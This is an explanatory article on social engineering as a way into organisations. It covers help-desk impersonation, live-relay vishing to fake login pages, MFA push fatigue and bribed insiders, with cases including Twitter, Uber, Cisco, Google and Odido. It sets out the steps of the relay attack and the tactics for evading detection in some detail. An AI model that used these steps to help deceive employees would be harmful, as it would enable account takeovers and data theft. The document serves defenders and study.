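# Social engineering of employees and help desks as a route into organisations

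## Logins, help desks and what initial access means

In computer security, social engineering means using deceit or pressure to get a person to do something that gives an attacker access. The target is usually an employee with an ordinary account or someone on the help desk, the internal or outsourced staff who handle IT requests such as password resets. If the attempt works, the attacker gains initial access, which is the first foothold inside an organisation's accounts or systems. The attacker then uses that access to pursue a further goal, which may be customer records, source code or a ransom.

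Initial access is an early step in an attack. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that many defenders use as a common vocabulary, and sorts those methods under fifteen goals. The first two, gathering information about the target and acquiring resources for the attack, come before entry. Initial access is the third. The other twelve mostly concern what an intruder does once inside, such as keeping the foothold, gaining higher permissions, moving between systems and stealing data. Real intrusions do not strictly follow this order, and attackers can use the same trick both to get in and to get further once inside. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes intruders who impersonated help-desk staff and administrators to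 get further into a network they had already entered.

Initial access covers any route into an organisation. MITRE's *Initial Access* gives as examples spearphishing (a deceptive message aimed at a chosen person) and attacks on weaknesses in public-facing web servers. It adds that a foothold can be short-lived, since a changed password may end it.

### How a company login works

An employee of a large company may use dozens of applications, such as email, chat, payroll and code repositories. Separate passwords for each would be inconvenient and risky, so most large companies use an identity provider, a service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra that logs staff in to all company applications. When the employee opens the payroll system, it redirects the browser to the identity provider's login page, where the employee types a password. Because passwords leak and people reuse them, the provider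 then asks for a second proof of identity, which is called multi-factor authentication (MFA). If both proofs are valid, the provider sends the payroll system a signed statement of who the user is, so the payroll system never handles the password. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to government systems, allow one system to authenticate a user for others in this way.

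Some second proofs withstand attacks better than others. One common kind is a short code sent by text message or shown in an app, which an employee can read aloud to a stranger or type into the wrong website. Another is a prompt on the employee's phone with a button to approve the login, which the employee can press even when somebody else started that login. The proof from a FIDO2 security key or a passkey is valid only on the genuine site, and the employee has nothing useful to read out or retype. Security engineers call this phishing-resistant authentication. The Cyber Safety Review Board singled out codes sent by text message and voice call as particularly vulnerable, and found that organisations using app-based or token-based methods withstood attacks better.

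Users would not tolerate repeating these steps at every click, so the login ends with a session token, the data that keeps a user logged in. NIST calls it a session secret. The browser typically stores the token in a cookie and sends it with each later request, and the application checks the token instead of verifying the user's identity again. Anyone who copies the token can act as that employee, without a password or second proof of identity, until it expires or an administrator cancels it. Device-bound session credentials partly address this by tying a session to one machine, so that a copy should fail on another. NIST's *Change Log* lists recognition of these credentials among the changes to the guidelines.

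This arrangement mostly improves security, because the company has one place to enforce MFA and one place to cut off someone who leaves. However, a single successful login can open every application the employee is allowed to use.

### The second door

Every login system needs account recovery, the process that restores access for someone who has forgotten a password or lost a second factor, such as a phone or security key. Recovery is a second way into the same account, and people run it or at least support it.

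The two doors rest on different evidence. Under the rules that NIST sets, a user who wants to add a new phone or key to an account must first log in with the proofs already attached to it. Recovery starts from the premise that the user cannot do so. NIST recognises four general substitutes:

- a recovery code that the user saved when the account was set up;
- a code sent to an address on file;
- a code sent to a trusted contact whom the user named in advance;
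- a repeat of part of the original identity check.

It also allows an organisation to use its own method, such as a conversation with an agent, if the organisation has analysed the risk and documented the choice. Many companies routinely use this last option. An employee rings the help desk, and the agent asks some questions, then resets the password or registers a new phone for the MFA prompts.

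Whether the help desk can detect an impostor then depends on the questions it asks. An outsider can often find out an employee number, a manager's name or a date of birth, so knowing these details doesn't prove that the caller is the employee. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that attackers collected personal details in advance, including the answers to security questions, and used them to persuade support staff to reset accounts over the phone. An account is only as secure as the weaker of its login and its reset process. Even if a company issues a security key to every employee, an attacker may still get into an account by calling the help desk and saying the key is lost.

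NIST expects account recovery to be rare, and accepts that it will be less convenient than logging in and may involve long waits. Its guidelines require a notice to the account holder after every recovery, with instructions for anyone who did not request it, and support for at least two notification addresses per account. For the most stringently verified accounts, they also require a biometric comparison with a sample taken at an earlier in-person session. But these rules are for government systems, and a private company may run its help desk as it likes. Help desks also exist to get people back to work, which gives staff a reason to act quickly.

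Automated account recovery can still depend on the judgement of another company's staff. Many self-service systems send a link or code to the user's phone number, and staff at the phone company can move that number. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets a victim's number moved to a SIM card the attacker controls, and then receives the victim's texts and calls. Lapsus$, one of the groups introduced below, took over online accounts through such recovery systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

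### Four ways through a person

The simplest way in is to get an employee to give up a login. Attackers do this by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks someone into revealing a login or running something harmful, or by voice phishing (vishing), which does the same over the phone. Either can lead the employee to a fake copy of the company's login page. Some of these pages collect only the password. Others sit between the employee and the real site and also capture the session token, so the attacker can use the session once the employee has completed a genuine MFA login. The attackers who entered Twitter in 2020 relied on phone calls and a fake login page.

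An employee can also approve the attacker's login. The attacker usually has the password already and needs only the second proof. MFA fatigue means sending repeated approval prompts until the account holder accepts one, and the Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the prompts sometimes came late at night. In a few cases the attacker also posed as the help desk in a chat and advised the employee to accept. Employees can be talked into approving more than a login. *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (Krebs, 2025) describes a campaign that began in May 2025, in which callers persuaded employees to connect a malicious app to their company's account at Salesforce, a service that holds customer records. The employees gave the app access without handing over a password, and the attackers took the data through it.

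In a help desk attack, the attacker poses as an employee and the help desk issues the attacker a new login. Deceiving someone with an invented identity and story is called pretexting, and the classic story is that of an employee locked out of their account. The July 2025 update to *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory by the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign partners, added a report of attackers who persuaded help desks to reset an employee's password and transfer the employee's MFA to a device the attackers controlled. The employee may have no part in the exchange, in which case their own caution could not have prevented it. The 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts is the best-known example of a help desk attack.

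The last way is to buy access from an insider, which needs no deception. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, paid employees and contractors handed over their logins, approved MFA requests, or used their internal access to carry out the attacker's instructions. Lapsus$ advertised as much as $20,000 a week for staff at phone companies who would perform SIM swaps. The security company Group-IB saw one set of attackers offer employees of the American telecoms company Comcast $3,000. Krebs reported that in November 2025 the group behind the Salesforce campaign was offering insiders a share of any ransom their employer paid. These are only advertised offers, and they don't show how many people accepted.

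Defences that work against one of these approaches can be useless against another. A security key protects against fake login pages, but it doesn't help if the help desk registers the attacker's own key, or if an insider logs in with a genuine one. The insider may also work for a contractor rather than the company itself. Many companies outsource their help desks and customer support, and the contractors' staff have access to several clients' systems at once.

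Real cases also don't always fit into one category. Some attackers buy working logins from initial access brokers, criminals who break into organisations and sell the access to others. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists social engineering, bribed insiders, malicious software and guessed passwords among the brokers' methods. An intrusion that starts with a purchased password may therefore have been possible because someone else deceived an employee earlier.

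### How a software flaw differs

The main alternative is an exploit, a technique or program that uses a software flaw to gain access. It often works without any employee doing anything, but it stops working at a company once the software's maker publishes a fix and the company installs it. Defenders worry most about zero-days, flaws that have no fix because the maker has not yet learned of them or has not had time to respond.

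Deception gives the attacker a valid account, and the log shows an employee signing in. The software works as intended, so there is no patch to install afterwards, although the company can change its procedures.

In the attacks the Cyber Safety Review Board studied, only a limited set of attackers entered through software flaws. Every flaw the Board observed was already well known and had a fix available, and researchers saw no zero-days. These findings strongly suggest that the attackers could break into well-defended companies without rare technical means. They are a poor guide to intrusions in general, because the Board chose to study attackers notorious for social engineering.

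Some groups use social engineering or exploit software flaws, whichever suits them. MITRE's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a profile of a group known mainly for impersonating IT staff, records one campaign in which the attackers also got in through a known flaw in ForgeRock OpenAM, a program for managing logins. Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters* lists zero-day exploits among that group's methods.

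### The Com and its overlapping labels

Many of the attackers in the best-known cases come from the Com, short for The Community. The FBI describes it as a primarily English-speaking online ecosystem of interconnected networks, with thousands of current or recent members, many of them minors. Its crimes extend well beyond computers, and the FBI uses the name Hacker Com for the subset that carries out intrusions, SIM swaps and cryptocurrency theft. The group names that recur are Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and is known for its intrusions at Nvidia, Microsoft and Okta. Scattered Spider is the security company CrowdStrike's name for the attackers behind a campaign that began in June 2022; other companies track much the same activity as UNC3944, Muddled Libra, Octo Tempest or 0ktapus. CyberScoop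 puts its victims at more than 100 businesses since 2022. ShinyHunters steals data and demands money not to publish it, and the FBI has linked it to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in extortion payments (Ticong, 2026, *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches*). In 2025 a group appeared under the name Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, which Krebs described as a presumed amalgamation of all three.

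Investigators disagree about how far any of these names refers to a fixed set of people. The FBI and CISA call Scattered Spider a cybercriminal group. Group-IB argues that the name covers separate clusters, not much larger than five people each, that learned the same methods from the same forums and chats. Some of the clusters it watched spoke of Scattered Spider as outsiders. It considers it highly probable that the people it tracks as 0ktapus have no direct relation to those who attacked the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op in 2025, although both sets of attacks are commonly given the same label. Group-IB also suggests that "Scattered Spider" and "the Com" may be two names for the same thing. Part of its evidence is private intelligence that others cannot check, but other security companies define the label in similarly loose terms. *Scattered Spider's Structure More Like a Cybercrime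 Collective* (Mascellino, 2026) draws from Group-IB's analysis the point that the attacks have continued despite the arrests, which the theory would explain.

Attackers add to the confusion by moving between groups and claiming well-known names, which help with extortion. After arrests disrupted ShinyHunters in the autumn of 2026, at least two other clusters began claiming to be the group. ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026) describes how the security company Cyble told them apart, using the original group's cryptographic signing keys and a forum account held since 2020. Investigators rarely have such strong evidence. More often they have a phone call, a fake login page and a familiar style, all of which a stranger can copy. The Cyber Safety Review Board treated the groups as a single class of attacker and studied their shared methods, without trying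 to settle who had done what.

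## Phone calls that send employees to a fake login page

The July 2020 intrusion at Twitter and a long run of data thefts in 2026 began in much the same way. Someone claiming to be from the IT department phoned an employee and sent them to a copy of the company's login page. During the call, the attacker entered whatever the employee typed there into the real page. Security researchers call this an adversary-in-the-middle attack, or a live relay.

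### From the first call to a working login

*Attackers call employees' personal phones to break into Microsoft 365 accounts* (Markovic, 2026) describes a campaign that Microsoft's researchers have followed since May 2026. To work out whom to call, the attackers appeared to gather details about staff and the company's structure from public sources, including professional networking sites. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Arctic Wolf studied a closely related campaign and found that the calls went most often to directors, vice-presidents and other executives. Executives' accounts presumably give access to more of the files worth stealing.

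Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to BlackFile*, set out what happens next, based on intrusions that Google's threat analysts studied:

1. The caller says that the employee must switch to a passkey or update their MFA, and directs them to a page that imitates the company's own login page.
2. The employee types a username and password. The attacker sees them immediately and submits them to the real identity provider.
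3. The identity provider asks for the second proof. The employee thinks this is part of the setup, and supplies the code or approves the prompt.
4. The attacker, who now has a session, opens the account's security settings and registers a new MFA device.

In the last step, the attacker adds their own device to the employee's account. A stolen session token expires, but this device can approve future logins for as long as it stays on the account. The cover story helps here too, because an employee who has just agreed to an MFA update will not be surprised by an alert about a change to their MFA.

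These attacks take some labour. Google's analysts found that the group behind BlackFile typically hired people to make the calls. Arctic Wolf found that somebody operated the fake page by hand for each victim, moving it through the stages of the Microsoft login as the real site responded.

### Why one-time codes and prompts do not stop a relay

One-time codes protect well against a thief who finds a password in an old leak and tries it months later. An authenticator app typically computes a new code every 30 seconds, and the server should refuse a code that it has already accepted. A relay gets around both limits because the attacker submits the code within seconds of the employee typing it into the fake page, while the code is still unused. The server receives a correct password and a valid code, with nothing in the code to show which page the employee typed it into.

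App prompts fail for a similar reason. The attacker starts a real login, so the identity provider sends a genuine prompt to the employee's own phone. The employee approves it because they believe they are signing in, so the attacker doesn't need to wear them down with repeated prompts.

NIST does not count any method that depends on typing in a code as phishing-resistant, because typing does not tie the code to a particular session. Security keys and passkeys do not have this weakness and would stop the callers. The callers' most common pretext is that they are installing this kind of protection, but Microsoft's researchers concluded that enrolling a passkey is often not their real aim.

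Some of the calls that Microsoft studied instead used device-code login, a feature for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions. The device shows a short code, and the user enters it on a genuine Microsoft page to log the device in. If the code comes from an attacker, the employee logs the attacker in. Checking the web address doesn't reveal the attack, because the address is correct.

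Some fake IT callers want remote access to a computer rather than a login. *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a group that targeted dozens of American law, financial and professional firms between January and May 2026, using phone calls to get remote access to corporate systems. Better login methods may do little once an employee has let the caller onto a computer where the employee is already signed in.

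### Twitter, July 2020

The fullest account of the Twitter intrusion comes from the New York State Department of Financial Services. The Department does not regulate Twitter, but it investigated partly because the attackers took over the accounts of several cryptocurrency companies that it does regulate (SecureWorld, 2020).

Twitter's staff were working from home because of the pandemic and reached internal systems through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the company's network. The VPN often had problems. On 14 July the attackers phoned several employees, said they were from the IT department, and offered to fix a VPN problem. CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* attributes the trick's success to how common these problems were.

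The callers sent employees to a copy of the VPN login page. According to the Department, the attackers entered each employee's details on the real site at the same time. This produced a genuine MFA prompt, which some employees approved. Others reported the calls to Twitter's internal fraud team.

The first account the hackers took did not have access to the tools they wanted. They used it to look through Twitter's internal websites and learn how its systems worked, and the next day they targeted employees who had the right access. In all, they tricked four employees into giving up their logins, according to FX News Group's *Investigation into Twitter hack targeting crypto firms results in call for new cybersecurity rules*.

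Twitter's staff used the tools to manage users' accounts, including changing the email address attached to an account. Whoever controls that address can reset the password, so it made no difference how carefully users had protected their own logins.

The attackers first took over accounts with short usernames, which collectors will pay for, then those of cryptocurrency companies, and then those of famous people and brands, including Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Apple. They used the hijacked accounts to promise to double any bitcoin that followers sent. Twitter later said the attackers had targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45 of them and opened the private messages of up to 36. They took more than $118,000 in bitcoin, according to Law Street Media's *N.Y. Department of Financial Services Releases Report On High-Profile Twitter Hack*. The Department credited cryptocurrency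 companies with blocking more than $1 million in further transfers.

That is a small sum for control of a presidential candidate's account less than four months before an election. The attackers wanted quick money and status, and they could have done far more harm if they had wanted something else.

The Department blamed Twitter as well as the attackers. Hinshaw's *NYS DFS Publishes its Investigative Report of the Twitter Hack of July 2020* (2020) lists a lack of leadership, vulnerability to social engineering, and a failure to deal with the new weaknesses created by mass remote working. Twitter had been without a chief information security officer since December 2019, and CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures prior to big account breach* reported that the company had not strengthened its security for remote work. The Department also proposed that the government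 designate large social media companies as "systemically important" and regulate their security, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020) explains.

Florida prosecutors charged Graham Ivan Clark, who was 17 at the time of the attack. He pleaded guilty in March 2021 and received three years in custody as a youthful offender, followed by three years of probation. Spain extradited Joseph O'Connor, a British man, to the United States, where a federal court in New York sentenced him to five years in prison in June 2023. His sentence also covered other crimes, including a SIM-swap theft of about $794,000 in cryptocurrency.

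### Google and the Salesforce calls

Attackers also succeeded against Google, which employs some of the people who study these attacks. That breach can't be explained by a badly run security department in an unusual year, as the Twitter case could be. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call*, published on 4 June 2025, described a campaign against Salesforce customers in which callers persuaded employees to connect a malicious app. That month, attackers used similar methods to get into one of Google's own Salesforce databases. Google disclosed the theft on 5 August.

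In these calls, the caller guided the employee to Salesforce's real setup page rather than a fake login page, and the employee entered a connection code there. The code linked the company's data to the attackers' version of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for exporting records in bulk. In some cases the attackers named the app "My Ticket Portal" to match their story on the phone.

As a secondary tactic, the callers sent some employees to a fake Okta page. They also asked directly for passwords and MFA codes, which they used to add the app. Afterwards they used stolen logins to get into the victims' other cloud services, such as Okta and Microsoft 365. Google has called its own case "similar" but has not described the call, so it is unclear how many of these steps the attackers used there.

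The damage at Google was modest. The database held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses, and the attackers copied some of it before Google cut off their access. Google described the stolen data as basic and largely public. Another victim also detected the intrusion quickly and revoked access after the attackers had copied about 10% of its data. In some of the intrusions, the ransom demand came months later, by phone or email, from people who claimed to be ShinyHunters and wanted bitcoin within 72 hours.

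Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, names the network equipment maker Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral as victims of similar attacks. A company's technical expertise seems to do little to protect the employee who answers the phone.

### Odido, February 2026

In February 2026, attackers stole the personal data of more than six million people from Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, in one of the largest data thefts in the country's history. *Odido Data Breach*, an entry in Have I Been Pwned's public catalogue of leaks, lists the types of data stolen: names, home addresses, dates of birth, bank account numbers, customer service notes, and passport and driving licence numbers. After an extortion attempt, the data appeared online in four releases on consecutive days.

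Dutch police say that a Dutch-speaking man phoned Odido's customer service department shortly before the theft and posed as a member of its IT staff. The Record's *Dutch police trace Odido telco cyberattack to suspected local accomplice* reports that the call helped trick employees into granting access. A phishing page then captured a login. The accounts belonged to customer service workers, whereas Arctic Wolf saw attackers pursue executives. Customer service workers can look up customer records, which these attackers wanted.

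Reports differ on whether the phone calls or the phishing came first in the Odido hack. Security Management's *Mogelijke betrokkenheid Nederlanders bij hack Odido* gives the police version, in which the call came first. Sources told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that phishing emails had already collected the passwords. In this version, MFA stopped the passwords from working on their own, so the callers only needed employees to approve a login. Security Management's *Odido hack begon met phishingmail en neptelefoontjes van ict afdeling* relays the NOS version and adds that the attackers took over several employees' accounts this way. The two versions may describe different calls.

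The public rarely hears one of these calls. In July, the police gave the caller an ultimatum to turn himself in. When he did not, they broadcast his voice on national television on 7 September, according to IamExpat's *Odido breach*, and released a reconstruction of the call that uses the recording. ShinyHunters mocked the police and threatened another attack in the Netherlands. The security researcher Troy Hunt said the method used no AI, "just a telephone and an old-school phishing page."

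Three Dutch regulators are investigating Odido. The consumer and markets authority, ACM, is examining whether the company took adequate measures to protect its customers' data, and is working with the data protection and digital infrastructure authorities.

### UNC6671 and its many brands

Google warned in January 2026 of a new wave of calls. ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns* describes callers who used the same MFA-update story and the same kind of login page. Google divided the activity among several clusters, which it numbers with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorised". UNC6671, which first used the name BlackFile, has the best-documented finances of these clusters.

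By May, UNC6671 had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and Britain. Larsen and colleagues judged the group to be independent of ShinyHunters, although it had used that name at least once to make a threat more convincing. The BlackFile site, where the group posted samples of stolen data, closed that month with a notice that BlackFile was shutting down "under this name".

A site called Redact appeared on 27 June, and its operators said that an exiled affiliate had hijacked the BlackFile brand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Links Redact Extortion Group to BlackFile Rebrand* (2026) reports that in August Google linked both names to three others: Pink, Helix and Falcon. Google made the link because attacks under the different brands used the same templates for fake login pages, and some shared web domains. In some cases attackers used one domain against two companies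 at once, and Falcon claimed one victim while Helix claimed the other.

Google thinks a single coordinated group is most likely behind the different brands, and suggests that using several may help it hide the total number of breaches. Google also says the brands could belong to breakaway affiliates, or to separate groups that share a phishing service, according to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions*. Shared templates can't show which explanation is right, since anyone who rents the same service would produce the same pages.

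The payments are easier to establish because bitcoin transactions are public. Between 7 January and 12 May, 18 BlackFile wallets received 141.65 bitcoin, worth about $10.69 million at the time. Opening demands typically ran from $1 million to more than $3 million, and the group often accepted cuts of 50% to 75%. In just over half of the cases that Google tracked, final payments averaged $750,000. At that average, the total would represent about 14 payments. This estimate is rough because Google may not have found every wallet, and its analysts had reported in May that the group often lowered its demands to the low six figures. Still, a group that pays some callers and rents some web domains can evidently make a large profit from a small number of victims.

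In April and May the group targeted large companies in manufacturing, property, healthcare and insurance. It moved to technology, transport and hospitality in June, and to private equity firms, law firms and credit rating agencies in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Hackers hit Wall Street's biggest names with a phone-call scam*, named the investment firms Blackstone and KKR and the exchange operator CME among the targets, and reported on 7 August that nobody had confirmed a breach. By September at least one company had done so. Goodwin's *Hackers are calling the vishing campaign targeting financial institutions* (2026) cites a major asset manager's disclosure to a state regulator that attackers had used social engineering to enter its cloud systems. Dozens of financial firms were targets, so many of the calls may have failed, though companies do not always have to disclose a theft.

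### The autumn of 2026

*Dialing for Data* (2026), published on 20 November by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines callers with ties to the Com. Unit 42 responded to numerous waves of these attacks, which became much more frequent around August, according to the summary of the research in IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026).

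Unit 42 tracked the attackers' intended targets through the web addresses they set up, many of which contain the name of the intended victim. In August, financial companies appeared about twice as often as healthcare organisations. Healthcare overtook finance in September, and the two were the most frequent targets in October. Australian organisations rose from under 1% of the addresses in August and September to about 13% in October, second only to American ones. These figures are useful because they don't depend on victims coming forward, but an address may never lead to a call, let alone a theft.

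Unit 42 also named two clusters, Vortex and Cinder, which it first saw in September and which overlap with UNC6671. Vortex concentrates on healthcare and pharmaceutical organisations, and its members add their own MFA device within minutes of a successful relay. In several cases they used the same device name, "Pixel 10a", at different victims, so defenders can search for it. Cinder reused session tokens from logins where the employee had chosen to stay signed in, which avoided further MFA prompts. Arctic Wolf thinks, with moderate confidence, that Cinder is a continuation of Pink.

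The attackers behind Helix used a malicious browser extension as well as a fake login page. Unit 42 found that the extension, which was named "Google Chrome", could record keystrokes, steal session cookies and give the attackers control of the browser. Even a phishing-resistant login would not protect a session in a browser that the attacker controls.

Some of the attackers return to an organisation weeks after a failed attempt. An employee who hangs up on a suspicious caller therefore protects the company only temporarily, unless they report the call and the company warns other employees.

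The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Okta had connected an active group of callers to another new extortion site, INCEPTION, whose operators remain unconfirmed.

### What changed after 2020

The relay has hardly changed since the Twitter intrusion, but attackers have adapted the steps around it to how companies now monitor their networks and store their data.

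Callers now often ring employees on their personal mobile phones. A company can log calls to its own lines and filter messages on its own devices, but it usually can't see activity on a private phone. In several of the cases that Microsoft's researchers reviewed, the only lead was an employee's memory of the call or text. A personal call also takes the employee away from the usual support channels, where a colleague might notice something odd. UNC6671 has sometimes made its calls appear to come from the help desk's real number, so caller ID is poor evidence of who is calling.

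Attackers have also changed the kind of address they use for the fake pages. They used to register a new domain that resembled the victim's, and companies learned to watch for such registrations. *ShinyHunters pivots to subdomain phishing & vishing* (Knowles, 2026) reports a warning from the security company ReliaQuest that attackers had begun to register generic domains and put the victim's name in the subdomain, the part of the address before the domain. The owner of a domain can create any number of subdomains without registering anything further, so one generic domain can serve for many targets, and a search of new registrations for the company's name will not find it. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers often used a domain within minutes of registering it, so blocking known addresses does not help much either.

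The largest change is that the 2026 callers, once inside, copy data from cloud services and threaten to publish it. Ransomware gangs traditionally encrypt a company's files and sell it the key, which requires running malicious software on many of its machines. Unit 42 found that the callers skip encryption entirely, which makes them faster. Companies now often keep their documents, emails and customer records in a few online services, so an ordinary employee's session may be enough to steal them. In one case, UNC6671 used a script to download more than a million files from a victim's Microsoft storage.

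This kind of theft is hard to spot because it looks like an authorised user opening files. Google's analysts found that Microsoft's logs recorded some of UNC6671's copying as files accessed rather than files downloaded. Many security teams treat access records as harmless. The analysts advise them to take both kinds of record equally seriously when a script is reading the files, and to look for volumes that no person could browse.

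Backups help a company recover from encryption, but they don't protect it against a threat to publish stolen data. To make victims take that threat seriously, some attackers have harassed staff. UNC6671 sent ransom notes from hijacked company email and Teams accounts, flooded employees' inboxes and left threatening voicemails for executives. In severe cases it resorted to swatting, making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone's home. As of May 2026, Google had not seen the group publish any victim's data in full. Odido's customers, however, did have their data published.

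## Login prompts repeated until someone approves

A fake login page collects both the password and the second proof of identity. Many attackers already have the password, however, and if the company uses push approval, they can keep sending login prompts until the employee approves one.

Push approval is the one-tap prompt on the employee's phone. It became popular because employees don't have to copy a code from one device to another. If the employee ignores a prompt, it expires, often after about a minute, and the login fails.

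### What the phone does not show

The prompt may show the application and the computer's rough location and operating system, but a basic prompt does not identify the browser window where the login began. An employee who logs in while an attacker is trying the same account may receive two prompts that look alike. If the employee approves the attacker's prompt, their own login may fail, and they will probably blame a glitch and try again.

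In a small laboratory study, *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* (Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021), participants accepted about 68% of the attacker's prompts when these arrived at about the same time as the prompt for their own login. When the attacker's prompt also showed the expected location, they accepted about 99%, almost the same as for genuine logins. The attacker in this experiment knew when the participant was logging in. People are probably much less likely to accept a prompt that arrives when they are not logging in.

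In *Exploring Phone-Based Authentication Vulnerabilities in Single Sign-On Systems*, Tolbert, Hess and colleagues ran similar attacks on 13 computer science students. Twelve reached the phone check, and none of them noticed the attack. Two of them saw a prompt showing a location thousands of miles away and the wrong operating system, and both went ahead. The researchers had supplied the account and held the phone up to a video camera, so the students had less reason for caution than they would with their own accounts. One student said that a second prompt seemed normal for that provider.

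Habit probably explains much of why people approve these prompts. In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) analysed login records from more than 2,500 people, nearly all students at the University of California, Irvine, who used the approval app Duo in 2024 and 2025. People took an average of 7.8 seconds to approve a prompt after entering the right password, excluding the slowest 5% of logins. That includes finding the phone, so they had little time to read the details.

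### Where the password comes from

The identity provider normally sends a prompt only after it has accepted the password, though with passwordless login a username may be enough. So for most employees, a prompt they did not cause is a sign that somebody else has their password. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) advises companies to investigate denied prompts for this reason.

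Many stolen passwords come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. Criminals sell these logins, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers bought many belonging to both their targets and the targets' contractors. Attackers can also try common passwords on many accounts, or try passwords stolen from one website on others, which works when people reuse them.

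### Uber, September 2022

Uber's *Security update* (2022), last revised on 19 September while the company was still investigating, traces the intrusion to a contractor. The attacker probably bought the contractor's Uber password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's personal device exposed it. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a prompt to approve the login. This kept the attacker out until the contractor accepted one of the prompts.

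The Hacker News (2022) reported that Group-IB had already found infostealer infections on the devices of at least two Uber employees, in Brazil and Indonesia. That fits Uber's explanation, although Uber did not say whether the contractor was one of them.

HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again* reports a different account from the attacker, who claimed to have texted an Uber employee while posing as corporate IT and persuaded the employee to reveal a password. Uber's update mentions no such message. Uber's version is probably more reliable about the prompts, because Uber had its own login records and the attacker had a reputation to build. But those records would not show a text sent to an employee's personal phone, and the attacker may well have sent one.

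From the contractor's account, the attacker got into several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in tools including G-Suite and Slack. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) attributes much of this wider access to administrator logins stored in scripts on a shared network drive. The attacker posted a message to the whole company on Slack and changed a network setting so that some internal sites displayed a graphic image.

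The attacker also downloaded some Slack messages and information from the finance team's invoice tool, and opened Uber's dashboard at HackerOne, where outside researchers report security flaws. Uber said it had already fixed any flaws that the attacker could read about there. It also said it had found no sign of access to the systems that run its apps, or to the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories. Uber blamed Lapsus$ or people affiliated with it.

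### Cisco, May 2022

Cisco, which sells Duo, had suffered a similar intrusion four months earlier. Its threat research team published an unusually detailed account that August (Cisco Talos, 2022). The attacker first took over an employee's personal Google account. That account held the employee's Cisco login, because the employee had saved it in Chrome and turned on password syncing.

The attacker then combined push prompts with phone calls. Over several days, callers with various accents claimed to be from support organisations the employee trusted and tried to persuade the employee to accept a prompt. The employee eventually accepted one, which let the attacker into Cisco's VPN. The attacker registered several new devices for MFA on the account and no longer needed the employee's help.

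Cisco's security team noticed the intrusion when the attacker gained administrator rights and began logging in to many systems. Before being removed, the attacker reached the domain controllers, which check logins across a Windows network, and copied employees' login data from them. The attacker also copied one employee's folder on the file-storage service Box. Cisco said the Box files were not sensitive, and found no evidence that the attacker had reached critical systems such as those for developing products or signing code.

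The stolen login data was the more worrying loss, and Cisco made everyone in the company change their password. For weeks afterwards, the attacker tried and failed to get back in by targeting employees who seemed likely to have changed only one character of their password. Talos concluded, with moderate to high confidence, that the attacker was an initial access broker with ties to Lapsus$ and to ransomware gangs. The attacker deployed no ransomware, but the activity looked like preparation for it.

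One password leaked from a contractor's own device and the other from an employee's private Google account, neither of which the employer controlled. An attacker can therefore have a working password even if the company has secured every laptop it owns.

### How often people approve by mistake

About 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, according to *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022). Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, based the figure on the company's studies but did not give their size or design.

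Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* draws on 15,000 push attacks against businesses that Duo's researchers catalogued between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them. This is consistent with Microsoft's figure because an attack can include several prompts. The true rate could be higher if the researchers missed successful attacks that looked like ordinary logins.

An attacker with many working passwords can get an approval even if each employee is unlikely to give one. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of approving, an attacker with working passwords for 100 employees has a 63% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 5%, 20 passwords give about the same chance.

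The Duo data also suggest that "MFA fatigue" is a misleading name for many of these attacks. Most people who accepted a fraudulent prompt had received between one and five, and only a very small number had received 20 to 50. In the United States the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people are logging in for the day. Talos thinks the attackers send a few prompts and then move on to the next person. Many of the people who approve presumably mistake the prompt for one they triggered themselves, rather than being worn down. The late-night prompts that the Cyber Safety Review Board described and the persistence of the Uber attacker may be more memorable than typical.

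A low success rate can still produce many intrusions. In the first quarter of 2024, the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents Talos responded to was a user accepting a fraudulent prompt. The share among all intrusions may be quite different, since Talos responds only when someone brings it in.

### Number matching

Number matching ties the prompt to a particular login screen. The screen displays a number, two digits in Microsoft's version, which the employee must type into the app to approve the login.

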